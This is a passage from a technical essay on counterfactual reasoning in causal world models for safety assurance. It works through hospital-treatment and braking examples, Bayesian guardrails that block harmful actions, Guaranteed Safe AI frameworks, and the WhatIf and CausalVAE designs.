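Evaluators can look for errors of this kind by carrying out the same interventions in the simulator and on a test track and comparing the results. They cannot check the simulator's coupling this way. A simulator generates its disturbances from a list of random numbers, and a paired run uses the same list twice. Which outcomes are paired therefore depends on how a programmer turned those numbers into winds and currents, possibly without thinking about counterfactuals. Two boat simulators with opposite couplings could both match every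 recorded voyage, but a model that passed the paired test in one would fail it in the other. To choose between them, someone has to measure the current or know how it acts on the boat.

Engineers of safety-critical systems face this as a problem of consistency. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) defines safety assurance as developing justified confidence that a system will operate acceptably safely in its intended context. The evidence comes from sources including the perception software, the planner, the simulator, the monitors that run during use, and the safety case, which is the structured argument that the system is safe. Zou points out that each may encode different assumptions about uncertainty and the limits of safe operation. For example, a simulator might assume dry roads while the safety case covers rain. Good results in simulation would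 then support a weaker claim than the one in the safety case.

Zou adds that assurance often requires knowing how safety changes when conditions such as visibility get worse, and past records may not show this. If drivers slow down in fog, for example, collision records will understate the danger of fog to a car that does not slow down.

In response, *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes writing down the conditions for safe operation as an explicit structural causal model that both people and software can check. The model covers the environment, the context and the system's own state, and engineers can use it to trace hazards and refine safety requirements. An explicit model can be wrong too, and the learned parts of the system may not work the way it describes. But it turns an assumption that no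 test could confirm into a condition that someone can monitor. The developers of the medical system might never find out whether it has model A or model B, but they could state that its approval covers only patients who take no other drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. A hospital could check that from the patients' prescriptions.

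## What makes counterfactual answers more reliable

Approving a medical system only for patients who take no other drug avoids some questions that it might answer wrongly, but does not improve its answers. The remedies below are meant to improve the answers, or at least to show how uncertain they are.

| Remedy | Faults it addresses | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Wrong arrows and equations, for the variables changed | Later cases resemble those in the experiment | Some cases get the worse option |
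| A range instead of one answer | None, but it shows how much hidden causes could matter | One patient's outcome does not depend on who else gets the treatment | The range is often too wide to decide |
| Several models at once | Wrong arrows, equations or coupling | One of the candidates is right | Heavy computation and too much caution |
| Correcting a prediction with the observed outcome | Wrong question to the model | The action and the disturbance act as separate forces | Larger errors where they do not |
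| Built-in causal structure | Potentially all four | The designers chose the right variables and structure | Labelled data, and sometimes worse ordinary predictions |

### Choosing an experiment

Suppose the hospital takes 1,000 new patients like those in its records and tosses a coin to decide whom to treat. About half of the severe patients and half of the mild ones then get the treatment, so severity no longer distorts the comparison. About 70% of treated patients recover and 55% of untreated ones, which gives the true gain of 0.15. Adjusting 1,000 old records for severity would give about as precise an estimate, but random assignment works even if nobody knows that severity matters. About 75 fewer patients recover than if all 1,000 were treated, because about 500 go without a treatment that raises the recovery rate by 0.15.

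An agent with many variables cannot randomise them all, so it has to choose. Take the three graphs that fit the same records, X → Z → Y, X ← Z → Y and X ← Z ← Y, in which each link copies its cause with one error in ten. If the agent gives each graph g a probability P(g), it can work out how much it expects to learn from an experiment with possible results r:

Σ_g P(g) Σ_r P(r | g) · log₂( P(r | g) / P(r) ).

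Suppose an agent gives each of three causal graphs a probability of 1/3, sets Z to 1, and sees X = 0 and Y = 1. This result has a probability of 0.45 under the first graph, 0.09 under the second and 0.05 under the third, so the first graph's probability rises to 0.45/0.59 = 0.76. Averaged over all possible results, setting Z yields 0.27 bits of information per trial about which graph is correct, while setting either X or Y yields only 0.13. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

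The experiment on Z is the better choice even for an agent that only wants to know whether X affects Y, since it yields 0.17 bits about that question, compared with 0.13 for the experiment on X. But this calculation assumes that one of the three graphs is right. Setting X many times and watching Y would reveal the effect of X even if all three were wrong. An agent that doubts its list of graphs therefore has a reason to test the action it intends to take.

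Robots can run such experiments themselves. Gupta, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI*, argue that this makes testing as important as theory, because researchers often cannot verify the assumptions needed to draw causal conclusions from records. They also warn that experiments may be too coarse to remove every misleading correlation. For example, a robot that can only switch on a whole row of lamps cannot tell which lamp warms the room.

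No experiment can determine the coupling by itself, so even after the coin-toss trial, the treatment might harm anywhere from 0% to 30% of patients. Repeating an action can help reveal hidden circumstances that stay the same. A robot that pushes the same block several times can learn the block's weight, and so how the block would have responded to a different push. The robot cannot repeat a gust of wind that struck during the first push, so the part of the answer that depends on the gust still rests on an assumption.

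### What the records alone allow

If nobody can run an experiment, a system can report every answer that the records allow. Of the 1,000 patients on record, doctors treated 500, and 290 of these recovered. If doctors had treated everyone, these 290 would still have recovered and the other 210 treated patients would not. Nobody knows what would have happened to the 500 untreated patients. If none of them would have recovered with treatment, the overall rate would be 0.29, and if all of them would have, it would be 0.79. With T = 1 for treatment and Y = 1 for recovery, the general rule is

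P(Y = 1, T = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1)) ≤ P(Y = 1, T = 1) + P(T = 0).

By the same reasoning, the recovery rate if no one were treated lies between 0.35 and 0.85, because 350 untreated patients recovered and it is unknown how many of the 500 treated patients would have recovered without treatment. The effect of the treatment is therefore between 0.29 − 0.85 = −0.56 and 0.79 − 0.35 = 0.44. These bounds assume that treating more people does not change the outcome for those already treated, for example by creating a shortage of nurses.

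This range always has a width of exactly 1, since the unknown share is P(T = 0) for one rate and P(T = 1) for the other. It also always includes zero. Each patient might have had the same outcome under either option, and no record of treatments and outcomes could contradict that. A million more records would make the ends of the range more precise but would never show whether the treatment helps. Only further assumptions can do that:

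| Added assumption | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.56 | 0.44 |
| The treated patients would have done no better than the untreated ones under either option | −0.12 | 0.44 |
| The treatment harms nobody | 0 | 0.44 |
| Severity is on record and is the only common cause | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The second row describes doctors who treat the patients with the worst prospects. The misleading comparison of 0.58 with 0.70 then becomes the worst case instead of the best estimate. Recording severity without assuming that it is the only common cause would not narrow the range at all, because there could still be another hidden common cause among both the severe and the mild patients.

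A range that includes zero is not evidence that the effect is zero. To get the best guaranteed recovery rate, a system should leave the decision to the doctors, whose current practice gives a known rate of 0.64. Treating everyone guarantees only 0.29, and treating no one guarantees 0.35. The cautious choice leads to fewer recoveries than treating everyone, which would actually give a rate of 0.70.

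If the doctors are not available, the system could try to limit its regret. Treating everyone could turn out to be worse than treating no one by as much as 0.56, or better by as much as 0.44. If the system treats a randomly chosen share f of the patients, its largest possible regret is 0.56f if the treatment does as much harm as it can, and 0.44(1 − f) if it does as much good as it can. Both are about 0.25 at f = 0.44, the share with the smallest worst case. Choosing patients at random also makes this an experiment. After about 1,000 patients, the interval for the treatment's effect would typically exclude zero, and the system could start treating everyone.

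### A probability for each causal model

A range treats every possibility alike, however far-fetched. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a way to weigh the possibilities in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate causal theories that explain the data, and another would average the theories' predictions. The weight of a theory τ after data D is

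P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) · P(D | τ),

where P(D | τ) is the probability of the data according to the theory. The prior weight P(τ) shrinks exponentially with the length of the theory, for example by half for every extra bit it takes to write down. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action is harmful, ordinary training may settle on either. The Scientist AI would instead report a probability of harm between the two predictions. In 2025, researchers had tried the methods for computing these weights only on fairly short theories about narrow subjects.

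The average is only as good as the weights. Suppose the hospital's records contain treatment and recovery but not severity, and the system considers one model with a hidden common cause and one without. Both fit the records perfectly, so further records never change their relative weights. The preference for short theories counts against the true model, because it has an extra variable. If that variable costs only one bit, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3:

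| Predicted recovery rate | Everyone treated | No one treated |
|---|---|---|
| Model without a hidden cause (weight 2/3) | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Model with severity as a hidden cause (weight 1/3) | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Weighted average | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Worst case | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The average wrongly favors withholding the treatment. If the extra variable took five bits to encode, the wrong model would outweigh the true one by 32 to 1. The worst case correctly favors treating everyone, but only by a narrow margin that depends on the numbers in this example.

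In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out how a guardrail could use the worst case to block dangerous actions. They assume that one theory in a set is correct, without knowing which. The highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts is then at least as high as the true probability. To exclude absurd theories, the guardrail ranks theories from highest to lowest weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it.

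Suppose four theories have weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and give an action a 1%, 2%, 30% and 90% chance of causing harm. With α = 0.1, the guardrail keeps the first three and uses their worst case, 30%. The weighted average over all four is about 9%, so a guardrail with a 10% limit would allow the action if it used the average and block it if it used the worst case.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, the true theory stays on the committee at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is there, the guardrail's estimate of the harm is never too low. This result holds even when theories make the same predictions about the data, as the two hospital models do. But if the true theory starts with a weight of one in a thousand and δ is 5%, α has to be below 0.00005. The committee may then include theories thousands of times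 less probable than the leading one, and any of them can block an action.

One test of these guardrails used a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a payout is too high. The payouts depend on a hidden pattern with 1,024 possibilities. Over 10,000 runs, guardrails with a very small α rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Guardrails with values in between performed much like one that used the average.

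### When every candidate is wrong

The guarantee fails if the true theory is not among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data, the weight then moves to the candidates closest to the true distribution of the data. The system may become more confident as it learns, even though all its theories are wrong. In the braking example, suppose every candidate is a straight line. As data from city driving accumulate, one line gains nearly all the weight and becomes the only one left in the committee. At 100 km/h, the guardrail then does not flag an obstacle 80 m ahead, although the car needs 100 m to stop.

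*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that a search may miss good theories. It compares the search to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, since one can never be sure of having found them all. It suggests giving the system all the theories that human scientists have proposed. That would add the correct curve for braking distance, but not a cause that nobody has thought of.

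*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification or puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so the framework requires the model to cover all effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, to allow for more outcomes than can really happen.

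For example, a model might allow any braking distance from 60 to 120 m at 100 km/h. It would predict braking distance poorly, but a proof that the car never hits anything under this model would also hold for the true distance of 100 m. This protects against a wrong equation without requiring anyone to know the right one. Somebody still has to choose a wide enough range, and a wider range makes the car drive more slowly.

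Dalrymple and colleagues prefer this approach to relying on tests alone. They point out that a million safe miles by a self-driving car would be weaker evidence of safety if other drivers later became more aggressive around such cars. The same change would undermine a proof if the world model left it out.

More recent work has not removed this dependence on the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn both a predictive model and a simplified version that software can verify, and that they correct deviations as they act. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error introduced by such simplification, but the combined system is still only a proposal. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that cites 163 works, still leaves open which measurements would connect a model's behavior to safety in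 operation.

### Causal structure inside the world model

Designers can also build the steps of counterfactual reasoning into the world model. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, describe such a design for robots that handle objects. Suppose a robot arm pushes a red block, which then hits a blue one, and someone asks what would have happened if the arm had lifted the red block instead. The model would answer in three steps:

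1. It infers the hidden situation from what happened, including the blocks' masses, the friction and the random disturbances.
2. It generates a new causal graph for the new action. The arrow from the red block to the blue one may disappear, because the blocks no longer collide.
3. It runs the same hidden situation through both graphs and adds the difference to the observed outcome. If neither action reaches an object, that object keeps its recorded outcome.

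The simpler correction, which adds the average difference between two actions, failed when a small disturbance determined whether objects touched. This design could do better in such cases because the difference it adds depends on the inferred situation.

The model would also help the robot decide whether to change its plan. Suppose the current plan works in 80% of situations and a new one in 90%. Switching could turn success into failure in anywhere from 0% to 10% of situations, depending on how the two plans' outcomes are coupled. A planner that simulated the plans separately would treat them as independent and get 0.8 · 0.1 = 8%. With a 5% limit on the risk of making things worse, the robot would reject a switch that might carry no such risk. Yang and colleagues instead compare both plans in the same simulated situations. If the plans' results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9,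 this cuts the number of simulations needed to find the better average by a factor of ten. This reduction doesn't require the right coupling, because the difference between the two averages is the same under any coupling.

The risk estimate depends on how the model links the outcomes of different actions. The design assumes that the recorded history contains everything that influenced the choice of actions, and that the hidden situation is the same whichever action the robot takes. To enforce the second assumption, the model is trained to predict the outcome of another action, infer the hidden situation from that prediction, and recover the original outcome. But a model that links the outcomes incorrectly can still pass this check. For example, if a boat landed at 0.9, the model might infer a current of U = 0.9 and wrongly use 1 − U for the other action. It would then predict 0.1, infer the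 same current from that prediction, and correctly recover 0.9.

Factual data cannot determine the coupling, so Yang and colleagues rely on the network's structure instead. The network could also learn the coupling from paired runs in a simulator, if the simulator's own coupling is correct. Yang and colleagues describe how to test the design but report no results, so there is no evidence yet that it predicts counterfactuals better than simpler models.

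*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* does report results for a less flexible design, which adds a causal layer to an existing world model. The layer learns a matrix A of influences among a fixed set of d internal variables. Training penalises

tr(exp(A ⊙ A)) − d,

which adds up the strength of every closed loop of arrows and is zero only if there are none. Because the set of variables is fixed, Yang and colleagues object that such a graph cannot naturally represent a new object or a contact that an action creates.

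After each test intervention, the model had to pick the true next state from a set of candidates. For three bodies moving under gravity, the layer raised the average share of correct picks across eight base models from 12% to 24%, and in one of the best cases from 11% to 41%. Across all four kinds of simulation, it raised the share in 21 of 32 comparisons and lowered it in 10. Some ordinary predictions became much worse. In simulated chemistry, one model's accuracy at ten steps ahead fell from 78% to 25%.

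It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the causal layer. In a separate test with one base model, the full method raised the share of correct counterfactual picks from 11.5% to 31%, but a version that bypassed the layer reached 27.7%. In the main comparison, the full method reached only 15% with the same base model, so the result seems to depend heavily on the details of training.

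The paper's proof that the method can identify the true graph assumes unlimited data, perfect training and internal variables that correspond to the simulator's true state. To create that correspondence, the researchers gave the model the true states during training. Without them, its accuracy at predicting the next state under ordinary conditions fell from 91% to 9%. A robot in a real kitchen would have no list of true states to learn from.
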